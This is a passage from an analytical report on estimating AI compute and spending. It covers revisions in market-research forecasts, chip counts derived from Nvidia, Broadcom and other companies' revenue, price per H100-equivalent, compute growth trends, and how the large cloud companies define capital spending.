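With this smaller base, growth in the first quarter of 2026 would be 49% instead of 33%.

The higher base of $67.4 billion for the first quarter of 2025 is more plausible than $60.3 billion. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) gives growth rates for GPU servers and servers with other accelerators that imply combined revenue of about $63 billion in that quarter. This exceeds $60.3 billion even before adding AI storage and any AI servers without accelerators. But with a first quarter of $67.4 billion, the four quarters add up to $325 billion, while IDC still gave $318 billion for the year in July.

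IDC therefore either restated at least one quarter or left an outdated annual total in its July release. Some evidence suggests that it restated the fourth quarter. In April, IDC put all AI servers in that quarter at $87.7 billion. Its July figures for accelerated servers alone were $47.5 billion with ARM-type processors and $42.7 billion with x86, which add up to $90.2 billion. Accelerated servers are only part of the AI server total, so IDC must have raised that total or used a broader category for the split.

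The equivalent sum for the third quarter is $81.7 billion, compared with the $84.0 billion reported in February for all AI servers. IDC may have restated the figure downward, or the difference may be AI servers without accelerators. Raising the fourth-quarter figure also widens the annual discrepancy, and IDC described spending in early 2026 as flat compared with the fourth quarter, which fits the original figure better. IDC does not list restated quarters in these releases, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what changed.

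Gartner's estimates for completed years have been steadier. In July 2025, Gartner (2025) put spending on data-centre systems at $333.4 billion in 2024, and the growth rate it published in April 2026 implies nearly the same amount. Its figure for 2025 rose by 2% between February and April 2026, then did not change.

### The Itanium forecasts

The AI forecasts were too low, but IDC is better known for a series of forecasts that greatly overestimated sales of servers with Itanium, a processor that Intel and HP developed. In 2000, IDC predicted Itanium server sales of $28 billion in 2004, according to The Register's *Intel and IDC at odds over Itanium's future* (2004). Actual sales were about $1.5 billion, or 95% less, according to Computable's *Verkoop Itanium servers ver beneden peil* (2005).

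IDC repeatedly lowered its forecasts for Itanium sales but still predicted rapid growth. In January 2004, it cut its forecast for 2007 from $8.7 billion to $7.5 billion because it expected more competition from processors such as AMD's Opteron, which could handle as much memory as Itanium and also run existing x86 software. Itanium sales had been $479 million in 2003, so they would have had to double every year to reach even the lower figure. Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC Itanium 2 Poised for Takeoff* (2006) describes a later forecast of $6.6 billion for 2009, which required growth of 36% a year from 2004. IDC based this forecast on a survey of 500 IT professionals, who had become more favourable towards Itanium.

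| Year forecast | IDC's forecast | Sales when IDC made it, or the nearest known year |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $28 billion (made in 2000) | Not yet established |
| 2007 | $7.5 billion (January 2004) | $0.5 billion in 2003 |
| 2009 | $6.6 billion (by February 2006) | $1.4 billion in 2004 |

In the second quarter of 2004, server makers sold 5,665 Itanium machines and about 60,000 with the competing Opteron processor, according to Gartner data in The Register's *Itanium sales fall $13.4bn shy of $14bn forecast* (2004). HP sold 85% of the Itanium machines. In a separate report, IDC acknowledged a "slower-than-expected ramp" in Itanium sales.

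The later forecasts are harder to check because, by 2009, neither IDC nor Gartner normally published Itanium sales as a separate category. The Register's *Itanium* (2009) used HP's results as a rough guide instead. Analysts may stop publishing a series when a product does badly, which makes it harder to assemble a fair record of past forecasts.

IDC was predicting which processor buyers would choose, and that is harder than predicting how much they will spend on servers. The same is true for AI hardware. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, IDC's figure for x86 accelerated servers fell from $51.9 billion to $34.6 billion, while its figure for servers with ARM-type processors rose from $29.8 billion to $53.0 billion. The total rose by only 7%, so a forecast could have been nearly right about the whole market and still wrong by a third about x86 servers.

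### How much error to allow for

Itanium and the AI boom are both extreme cases, so they don't show how accurate technology-market forecasts usually are. A proper test would compare every forecast a firm made in a given year with the outcome, after adjusting for changed definitions. IDC and Gartner don't include such a comparison or error bands in their forecast releases.

The firms can reply that their forecasts serve a different purpose. Gartner presents its quarterly reports as helping clients understand market opportunities and challenges. A company deciding how many servers to build next quarter needs the best current estimate, so it benefits when analysts quickly replace old ones. Both firms also revise their forecasts publicly. IDC explained in October 2025 that it had dropped an expected slowdown from its forecast, and Gartner discussed the reasons for its increases in April and July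 2026.

This is a good defence of frequent revisions, but it does not make a forecast for 2029 reliable enough to use in a model of compute. The firms are also not fully open about their revisions. When IDC published $47.4 billion for the first half of 2024, it did not mention that it had published $31.8 billion three months earlier. Readers therefore have to keep the old releases to see how much a figure has changed.

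The allowances below are judgements based on these few cases. They are wider than some of the revisions because a figure can be wrong even if it is hardly revised. For example, Gartner and IDC differ by 8% on AI servers in 2025, even though the year is over.

| Kind of figure | Observed revision or error | Reasonable allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Completed year | Gartner: 0–2% | ±10% |
| Completed quarter or half-year | IDC: about 3% for one quarter, 49% for one half-year | ±15% after a second release, much more before it |
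| Current year, from July onwards | Gartner: 3–7%; IDC: 5% | ±15% |
| Current year, in February | Gartner: 35% | ±35% |
| Next year | Gartner: 51% | A factor of 1.5 either way |
| Three to five years ahead, whole market | IDC: heading for a factor of nearly 4 | A factor of 4 either way |
| Several years ahead, one product | IDC on Itanium: a factor of 19 | No useful band |

The bands extend both above and below the forecasts, even though recent forecasts were nearly all too low. Raising every new forecast to correct for this would assume that analysts will keep underestimating the boom, but they had already raised their expectations a great deal by 2026.

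The error in a growth rate also depends on the time between the two figures. If one year's figure is 10% too low and the next year's is 10% too high, the growth factor between them is 22% too high. If the figures are four years apart, the same errors make the annual growth factor only about 5% too high. Figures for completed years several years apart are therefore a much safer basis for estimating growth than figures for two consecutive quarters.

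Mixing figures from different releases can distort growth rates calculated from IDC's data, as it did for Gartner's AI services. IDC's latest figures put AI infrastructure spending in the first half of 2025 at about $149 billion, assuming IDC has not revised its second-quarter figure. That is 4.7 times the figure for the first half of 2024 that IDC published in November 2024, but only 3.2 times the one it published in February 2025.

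## Counting AI chips from Nvidia's and Broadcom's revenue

Publicly traded chip companies have to report their revenue, so an analyst who uses their accounts doesn't have to guess what a market-research firm included in its total. Epoch AI uses this revenue to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia and AMD have sold and how many TPUs Google has bought from Broadcom. Most of the uncertainty in these estimates is about which chips the companies sold and at what price, which they rarely disclose.

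### Nvidia's fiscal 2025, step by step

The calculation begins with revenue from Nvidia's data-centre division, which excludes gaming cards and chips for cars. This was $115.3 billion in fiscal 2025 (February 2024 to January 2025). About $13 billion came from networking, the cables and switches that connect chips. Nvidia calls the remaining $102.3 billion compute, but it includes some software and cloud rental, worth about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumes hardware makes up 95–99% of compute revenue. At 97%, hardware revenue comes to $99.2 billion.

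Nvidia doesn't consistently publish sales by chip, so Epoch AI works out each chip's share from managers' comments when presenting results. For fiscal 2025, Nvidia reported $11 billion in sales of its new Blackwell chips, all in the last quarter. The H20, its chip for China, made up about 13% of sales. The rest came from the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory. Epoch AI counts these two together because Nvidia never reported them separately. The H20, H100 and H200 all belong to the Hopper generation.

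Dividing each amount by an average price gives a number of chips, and multiplying that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives H100e. The ranges in this table come from the top and bottom of Epoch AI's price range for each chip.

| Chip | Revenue, billions | Price | Chips, millions | H100e per chip | H100e, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 | $25,000–32,000 | 2.67 (2.35–3.01) | 1 | 2.67 (2.35–3.01) |
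| H20 | $12.9 | $10,000–15,000 | 1.06 (0.86–1.29) | 0.15 | 0.16 (0.13–0.19) |
| Blackwell | $11.0 | $33,000–42,000 | 0.30 (0.26–0.33) | 2.53 | 0.75 (0.66–0.84) |
| Total | $99.2 | | 4.02 (3.48–4.64) | | 3.58 (3.14–4.05) |

Epoch AI's own table lists 3.3 million H100e of Nvidia chips for calendar 2024, including the same 2.67 million H100s and H200s. Most of the difference comes from Blackwell chips sold in January 2025, which is part of Nvidia's fiscal 2025.

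Varying the prices within their range changes the total by about 13% in either direction. The total also depends on how revenue is split between chips. If $5 billion of the revenue attributed to H100s actually came from Blackwell chips, the total would be about 160,000 H100e, or 5%, higher.

Dividing all $99.2 billion by the H100's average price of $28,200, without splitting the revenue by chip, gives 3.52 million H100e. This is within 2% of the detailed estimate, but only by coincidence, because overstating the compute in H20s almost exactly offset understating the compute in Blackwells. For the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, the same method gives about 4.2 million H100e, while Epoch AI's table gives 6.7 million for a period less than a month longer. The gap is larger because most of the revenue by then came from Blackwells, whose compute the simpler method understates.

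Reported prices for the H100 vary widely. In March 2024, analysts quoted by CNBC put it at $25,000 to $40,000. That September, the Financial Times quoted a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000 to $23,000. Public listings for complete servers came to about $35,000 per chip. The H200 should cost more, since it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Epoch AI's figures for memory costs and Nvidia's margin suggest a difference of about $4,000.

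### Nvidia's reported growth

Networking revenue has to be subtracted from Nvidia's data-centre revenue because it doesn't grow at the same rate as chip sales. In the quarter to October 2025, data-centre revenue rose by 66% from a year earlier but compute revenue rose by 56%, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Networking revenue grew by 162%. Using data-centre revenue to measure the growth of chip sales would have overstated the growth factor by 6% (1.66 instead of 1.56).

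A year later, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for one quarter, almost as much as in the whole of fiscal 2025. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) divides this into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other businesses. This customer breakdown is useful for studying demand, but counting chips requires the split between compute and networking revenue.

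Quarterly growth can also mislead when quarters differ in length. Nvidia forecast total revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, up 12% from $115.8 billion, but secwatch.observer notes that the quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise by only 4%.

Company accounts can also be wrong. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) mentions an accounting investigation of Nvidia by the SEC, the US markets regulator. If Nvidia had to move revenue from one quarter to another, the chip counts for those quarters would change too.

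### The check against Nvidia's disclosure

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells outside China through October. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the second figure equals 3 million chips as buyers usually count them. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwells.

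The model is therefore about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 6.84 million in the model and 7 million in Huang's figures. They cancel less in compute, because each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e. The model's total is 10.7 million H100e, and Huang's is 8% higher at 11.6 million.

The Hopper figure isn't a fully independent test, because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to them. At $25,000 each, $126 billion would have bought about 5 million chips, and rounding can't explain the difference from Huang's 4 million.

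The gap may arise partly because Nvidia sells some servers whole, so its compute revenue includes payment for parts other than AI chips, such as processors, memory and metal. A 2023 article put these servers at 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If those parts make up 28% of a server's price, as in the eight-chip example, they account for under 6% of revenue, or about $7 billion of the $126 billion. Sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip that Epoch AI leaves out of its split, might explain another $2 billion to $3 billion. Rounding and mistakes in dividing revenue between generations would have to explain the rest, which is more than half of the $26 billion gap.

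Moving revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would improve both counts, but not by enough. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent about $8 billion, which would buy a little over 200,000 Blackwells at Epoch AI's average price of about $39,000, but the shortfall is 460,000. Epoch AI's Blackwell price is probably also too high. Dividing its estimate of Blackwell revenue by 3 million chips gives about $33,000 each, within the $30,000 to $35,000 that analysts at the bank HSBC estimated.

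Blackwell prices are hard to establish because Nvidia's customers mostly buy the chips in racks of 72, with processors and networking built in. SemiAnalysis put the price of a rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, and HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of the rack price is counted in Nvidia's networking revenue, and part goes to the other companies that assemble the rack. Some buyers may also have chosen cheaper, slower versions of the chip. If so, Huang's 3 million chips would provide less compute than 3 million of the chips in Epoch AI's model, and the 8% gap in compute would shrink.

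### Google's TPUs from Broadcom's revenue

Google publishes neither the number of TPUs it buys nor what it pays for them. Broadcom, which supplies them, reported $12.2 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors in its fiscal 2024. Its managers have said that custom AI chips make up 65–70% of this, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion, and networking chips make up the rest. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024. Subtracting this leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

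For 2025, the same steps give about $13 billion of custom-chip revenue, of which Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to Google. Other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

To get a price, Epoch AI first adds up what a TPU costs to make: the processor itself, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and the power supply, circuit board and testing. It then adds Broadcom's profit:

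price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v7 costs between $4,600 and $5,500 to make. Epoch AI thinks Broadcom's gross margin is around 60%, and Epoch's median estimate of the chip's price is $12,000.

The margin has a large effect on this result. For a chip that costs $5,000 to make, a 50% margin gives a price of $10,000 and a 65% margin gives $14,300. If Google spent $12 billion on that chip alone, it would get 1.2 million chips at the lower price and 840,000 at the higher one. Most evidence on margins comes from remarks to investors. For example, Broadcom's chief executive rejected a suggestion that its margins had fallen to 45–50%. Outside estimates of the v7's price are $8,000, $12,000 and $13,000.

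The mix of models is also uncertain, though less so for TPUs. Nvidia sells old and new generations side by side for several quarters, while Google's suppliers tend to switch from one TPU to its successor with little overlap. Epoch AI dates these switches using product announcements and conversations with experts.

Counting only Nvidia's chips would miss a much larger share of compute than of spending. Epoch AI's table lists $116 billion of Nvidia chips and $10.3 billion of Google's TPUs for January to about the end of October 2025. The TPUs made up 8% of the combined spending but 24% of the combined compute.

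### Amazon and other chip makers

Amazon designs its own chips, called Trainium, and has them made by suppliers whose accounts don't give a usable total. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) instead estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from the data centres that house them. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that two data centres built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million. The paper estimated that these sites had about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gave a total of 2.5 million by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

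On 5 February 2026 Amazon said that it had 1.4 million chips, and Epoch AI adopted that figure. The first estimate was therefore 1.8 times too high, and Amazon's number was well outside the estimated range. Both steps of the reasoning contributed to the error. Epoch AI now estimates that the two sites had about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, which was about 74% of the total rather than half.

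The investment bank Morgan Stanley had come closer, forecasting in early 2025 that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be produced that year. It based the forecast on how much packaging capacity Amazon had booked at the manufacturer TSMC. You et al. knew of the forecast but thought it seemed too low. Their mistake would be serious for anyone studying Amazon or Anthropic, but it had little effect on the world total, since 1.1 million Trainium2 chips amount to about 740,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

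AMD's accounts are less helpful than Nvidia's because AMD reports AI chips and ordinary server processors together. Its data-centre revenue was $12.6 billion in 2024, of which the company said AI chips brought in more than $5 billion. No revenue model exists for Huawei, and analysts' estimates of its 2025 output of the 910C, its main AI chip, range from about 300,000 (Bloomberg) to 653,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI uses about 600,000.

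Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, publishes both its revenue and the number of chips it makes and sells, which allows a direct test of revenue as a proxy for chip sales. Its data-centre revenue rose 5.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, from 1.17 billion to 6.48 billion yuan. Epoch AI estimates that sales of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, rose 4.4-fold, from about 25,000 to 110,000. The average price rose by 26%, perhaps because ByteDance, which bought most of the chips in 2024, had negotiated a discount. Revenue alone would therefore have overstated the growth factor for chips by the same percentage.

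### What a dollar buys from each seller

The next table shows each chip's price divided by its H100e. The prices are Epoch AI's estimates or the midpoints of its ranges, and they exclude the rest of the server.

| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Cost per H100e | H100e from $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 | 2.27 million |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 | 1.92 million |
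| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $6,000 | 1.68 million |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 | 1.06 million |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.54 | $10,800 | 0.92 million |
| Nvidia GB200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 | 0.68 million |
| Nvidia GB300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 | 0.59 million |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 | 0.40 million |
| Huawei 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 | 0.38 million |
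| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | $8,500 | 0.26 | $32,700 | 0.31 million |

If buyers move $10 billion from H100s to TPU v7s, the same spending buys 1.92 million H100e instead of 400,000. Part of this difference comes from three years of technical progress, because the H100 went on sale in 2022 and the v7 in 2025. The Blackwell-generation GB300, Nvidia's best-selling AI chip in late 2025, is a fairer comparison. Moving $10 billion from GB300s to TPU v7s adds 1.33 million H100e, so the same money buys 3.3 times as much compute. If buyers had been spending $100 billion entirely on GB300s, moving $10 billion of it to TPU v7s would raise total compute by 23%.

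Most of the remaining price difference is profit rather than technology. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell B200, the chip inside the GB200, costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make. That is $2,500 to $2,800 per H100e, depending on whether one uses the chip's rating inside a GB200 system or its roughly 10% lower rating alone. A TPU v7 costs Broadcom about $2,200 per H100e. The B200 therefore costs 15–25% more to make per H100e, but at the prices in the table the GB200 costs 2.8 times as much. Nvidia keeps about three quarters of its revenue as gross profit (74.8% in the latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026)), while Google pays only Broadcom's smaller margin.

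The comparison also understates Google's costs because it leaves out what the company spends on designing its chips. Epoch AI notes that Google's and Amazon's chip prices are closer to procurement costs than to market prices. Google and Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, who pay more for them than Google does. A TPU sold to Anthropic therefore adds more to hardware spending than one Google keeps, even though both perform the same number of operations.

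Changes in margins can also affect growth rates. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027, but the margin alone doesn't show whether the cause is lower prices or more expensive memory. If the cause is lower prices, each dollar of revenue will represent about 13% more chips, but if it is more expensive memory and prices stay the same, the number of chips per dollar won't change.

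Custom chips have a smaller cost advantage when the whole system is counted, because networks, buildings and electricity cost money whichever chip the buyer chooses. The Decoder reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that owning and running a TPU v7 costs Google 44% less in total than a comparable GB200 system, while the chip alone is 68% cheaper. After adjusting for the chips' performance ratings, Google gets about 1.6 times as much compute per dollar of total cost with TPUs, and 2.8 times as much per dollar spent on chips. A shift to TPUs therefore distorts a series of chip sales more than a series that covers the full cost of data centres.

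### Peak speed and delivered performance

All these figures use the speed on a chip's specification sheet, which is the number of operations per second it could perform if its arithmetic units never had to wait. In practice, they often wait for data. To generate text, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and if fetching takes longer than calculating, faster arithmetic units don't speed up the work. In large jobs, chips also wait for data from one another. According to Epoch AI, software, model design and network layout affect real speed too.

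Because H100e ignores all of this, an H100 and an H200 both count as 1, although the H200 can hold larger models in its memory. The GB200 and the GB300 both count as 2.53, and the GB300 costs 16% more per H100e. But the GB300 gives 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200 by Epoch AI's other measure, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The results probably differ because the GB300's main gain in speed is in 4-bit arithmetic, which an 8-bit measure leaves out.

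SemiAnalysis has measured how fast TPU v7s and Blackwell chips run a model. When each user received 20 tokens (pieces of words) a second, the v7 produced 9,364 tokens a second, against 8,903 for the B200 and 8,925 for the B300, the chip in the GB300. At most other speeds tested, the TPU didn't outperform Nvidia's chips. At SemiAnalysis's estimated hourly costs, the TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300.

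Those advantages are well below the factors of 2.8 and 3.3 that chip prices and peak speeds suggest for the corresponding Nvidia systems. Much of the difference arises because hourly costs include more than the chip. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's own cost at about $1.03 per chip-hour and an outside buyer's higher, so the advantage also depends on who is paying.

H100e would overstate growth in computing work if chips came to run further below their peak speed. If real workloads fell from 40% to 36% of peak speed in a year when peak capacity grew 3.3-fold, the work done would grow only about 3-fold.

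### How fast the world's AI compute is growing

Epoch AI adds up the estimates for each company and fits a trend to the compute sold each quarter. It estimates that this amount has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, and so doubles about every seven months. Over four years, the lower bound compounds to 53-fold growth and the upper bound to 283-fold, so a long forecast is far more uncertain than the annual interval suggests.

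The interval reflects how well a straight line fits the quarterly figures on a logarithmic scale. It doesn't cover errors in prices or in the choice of companies. Fitting the same kind of line to the quarters in Epoch AI's table up to September 2025 gives growth of 3.3 times a year for Nvidia alone, 3.5 for Nvidia and Google, and 3.9 for every company listed. The last figure is too high because AMD, Huawei and Amazon enter the table only in 2024, and their earlier sales count as zero. The trend is fitted to quarterly sales, and these three companies supplied about a quarter of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI expects their missing sales to matter little because they made up less than 10% of production as of early 2024, but that is their share of the cumulative total.

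The table also still includes 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but this changes the growth rate only slightly because Epoch AI reduced its figures for both 2024 and 2025.

Growth has slowed since the first rush to buy H100s. Sales were 5.9 times their year-earlier level in the last quarter of 2023 and 2.9 times in the third quarter of 2025. Jason Li's November 2026 estimate is that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, which is just below the low end of Epoch AI's interval for the longer period.

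Nvidia's latest accounts are consistent with growth of about that size. Its data-centre revenue rose by 110% in the year to October 2026. If compute made up the same share of that revenue as before and each dollar bought 30–49% more of it, Nvidia sold 2.7 to 3.1 times as much compute as a year earlier. If higher memory prices cancelled out the improvement in chips, it sold only 2.1 times as much.

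The total number of H100e has also changed between releases. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million. Later versions of the data put it at about 20 million at the end of 2025, even after the cut to Amazon's figure. Much of the increase comes from adding the rest of the fourth quarter, because the first release used company accounts that stopped around October.

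Epoch AI leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras. It believes these make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. The count also omits Amazon's Trainium3, released in December 2025. If large buyers increasingly used their own designs, these omissions would make the measured growth rate too low. Epoch AI also excludes gaming cards. Its totals include chips that have been retired or are awaiting installation.

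## Capital spending by the large cloud companies

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, the largest buyers of AI chips, report their capital spending every quarter and forecast it up to a year ahead, before chip makers can record the sales. This spending also covers chips that don't appear separately in any supplier's accounts, such as Amazon's Trainium. But it includes much more than chips, and the four companies define it differently.

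### What capex contains

Google's parent company, Alphabet, spends most of its capex on what it calls technical infrastructure. The term covers Alphabet's own TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs, networking equipment, and data centres, which the company mostly builds but sometimes leases. A data centre requires land, a building, and power and cooling equipment.

The companies' definitions of capital expenditure (capex) differ mostly in how they treat leases. Accountants treat a lease that covers most of an asset's life (a finance lease) much like a purchase with borrowed money, and other leases (operating leases) more like rent. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft includes the full value of new finance leases in its capex, along with equipment it has received but not yet paid for. For finance leases, Meta includes only the repayments. Alphabet includes only the cash it pays for property and equipment. If each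 company took out a $10 billion finance lease on a data centre, Microsoft's capex would rise by $10 billion at once, Meta's would rise gradually as it repaid the debt, and Alphabet's wouldn't change.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by adding together cash payments and new finance leases from the companies' regulatory filings. For these four companies and Oracle, it finds that spending grew 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts the five companies' total for 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars.

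### Totals for 2024 to 2026

Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, an annual review by Charles Fitzgerald, also includes finance leases. The 2024 figures for individual companies in the next table are calculated from its 2025 figures and growth rates. The last column shows the companies' own forecasts (guidance) at the end of October, as reported in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

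| Company | 2024, billions | 2025, billions | Growth | Guidance for 2026, billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $84 | $134.7 | 61% | $220 |
| of which its cloud division, AWS | $53 | $96.5 | 81% | "The majority" |
| Microsoft | $76 | $118 | 56% | $170 |
| Google | $53 | $91.5 | 74% | $195–205 |
| Meta | $39 | $72.2 | 84% | $135–145 |
| Total for the four companies | $251 | $416 | 66% | $720–740 |

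The four companies spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Their capex will grow by 75% this year if they reach the middle of their guidance. The dollar amounts depend somewhat on how capex is defined. For example, Epoch AI puts Microsoft's 2025 capex at about $110 billion, 7% below the figure in the table.

### The share that buys servers

None of the four companies reports how much it spends on AI chips. Google and Microsoft come closest, because they break down their capital spending by type of asset.

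About 60% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure in 2025 went to servers and 40% to data centres and networking, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), and the company expected a similar split in 2026. In October 2026 it grouped networking with servers instead and gave a split of 65% for the two together and 35% for data centres. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that spending shifted towards servers. If networking took 10% of the total, the share for servers alone fell from 60% to 55%.

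Microsoft separates short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and ordinary processors, from long-lived ones such as buildings. Short-lived assets made up roughly half of its $34.9 billion of capex in the quarter to September 2025 (Directions on Microsoft, 2025) and about two thirds of $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Spending on them rose by more than half in nine months, while total capex rose by 17%. Some of the increase went to higher component prices and some to ordinary processors. The share also falls whenever Microsoft signs a large data-centre lease, so a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

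Amazon reports AWS separately from the rest of the company, but AWS's spending includes buildings and ordinary servers. Fitzgerald puts AWS at over 73% of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, although the amounts he gives ($51.1 billion out of $78.7 billion) come to 65%.

The best available guide to Meta's spending on computing hardware is an estimate of its purchases from Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's sales to Meta and Microsoft, which both rely mainly on Nvidia chips, reached about 30% of those companies' capital spending in 2024.

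### What the series misses or counts awkwardly

The largest capital expense unrelated to computing is Amazon's retail business. Amazon spent $38 billion in 2025 on assets outside AWS, including warehouses, trucks and a satellite constellation. Reports often attribute all of Amazon's capex to AWS. For example, the trade publication Channel Dive wrote that AWS would spend roughly $125 billion in 2025, but AWS's capex that year was $96.5 billion.

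Hardware that the four companies rent under operating leases or cloud contracts isn't in their capex. Epoch AI noted in an analysis of data up to mid-2024 that Microsoft rented computing power from Oracle and smaller cloud companies. In late 2025 Meta signed large deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The hardware's owner counts it as capex, so a worldwide series would include it, but a series for the four companies includes it only if one of them owns it.

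Meta also keeps some data centres off its balance sheet. It owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and outside investors own the rest. Meta will pay to use the sites from 2028 and 2029, and Platformonomics reports that Meta treats the payments for the Louisiana site as an operating expense. About $33 billion of investment would therefore never appear in Meta's capex.

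Depreciation rules don't normally affect capex, but a change in depreciation assumptions lowered Microsoft's capex forecast because it affected how the company classifies leases. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, below the 75% that accountants commonly use as the threshold for a finance lease. More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore be operating leases, which it leaves out of capex. For this reason alone, the company lowered its capex forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion, without changing its investment plans.

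Depreciation is a poor substitute for capex. Google's capex rose 74% in 2025, but its depreciation rose only 38%, because most of that depreciation was on equipment it had bought in earlier years. Google generally spreads the cost of servers over six years, whether or not it keeps them that long.

Payment timing also distorts capex as a measure of hardware received. At the end of 2025, Amazon had received more than $10 billion of infrastructure that it hadn't yet paid for. Deposits have the opposite effect because the buyer pays before the equipment arrives. Alphabet warns that the timing of payments can make its reported capex vary. Its contracts for future purchases, which totaled $924 billion in September 2026, don't count as capex until it pays under them.

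Google's accounts will also become harder to interpret as it sells more TPUs. Chips it buys for resale are inventory, not capex, and Fitzgerald quotes Google as saying this inventory reduced its free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, and those chips won't appear in Google's capex either.

The series excludes many other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest belonged to smaller cloud companies, AI developers such as xAI, Chinese companies and others. Nvidia attributed 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 to "sovereign AI", projects that governments promote but companies usually own.

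### Why new compute grew faster than capex in 2025

With capital spending up 70% and the usual 30% improvement in chips, the growth rule gives 2.2 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.7 times is 22% higher.

A rise in the AI share of capex from, say, 25% to 30.5% would close this gap. There is little sign of such a rise in Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's AI sales have grown about 70% a year since the surge of 2023, as fast as hyperscalers' capex. At that rate, Nvidia's data-centre revenue would have risen from $115 billion in fiscal 2025 to about $196 billion a year later. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of customers' shares, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta would have bought about $55 billion of the first amount and $100 billion of the second, or 22% and 24% of their capex.

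The share of capex going to Nvidia therefore grew by a factor of about 1.09 at these four companies. This figure is uncertain because Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's purchases partly because of Meta's capex. The growth in share also did not raise the world total, since Nvidia's sales to other customers grew more slowly than its total sales. Individual companies may have shifted further towards AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes a recent $68 billion of additions to Microsoft's physical assets mainly to AI-related purchases. Excluding Amazon's retail assets raises the four companies' capex growth in 2025 only from 66% to 71%.

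Faster growth among other buyers is even less likely to be the cause. The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, so their holdings grew by a factor of 1.4 relative to everyone else's. Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Dell'Oro that worldwide data-centre capex grew by 57% to $726 billion in 2025. Subtracting the spending of AWS, Microsoft, Google and Meta leaves growth of about 44% for all other buyers, which is slower than the worldwide rate.

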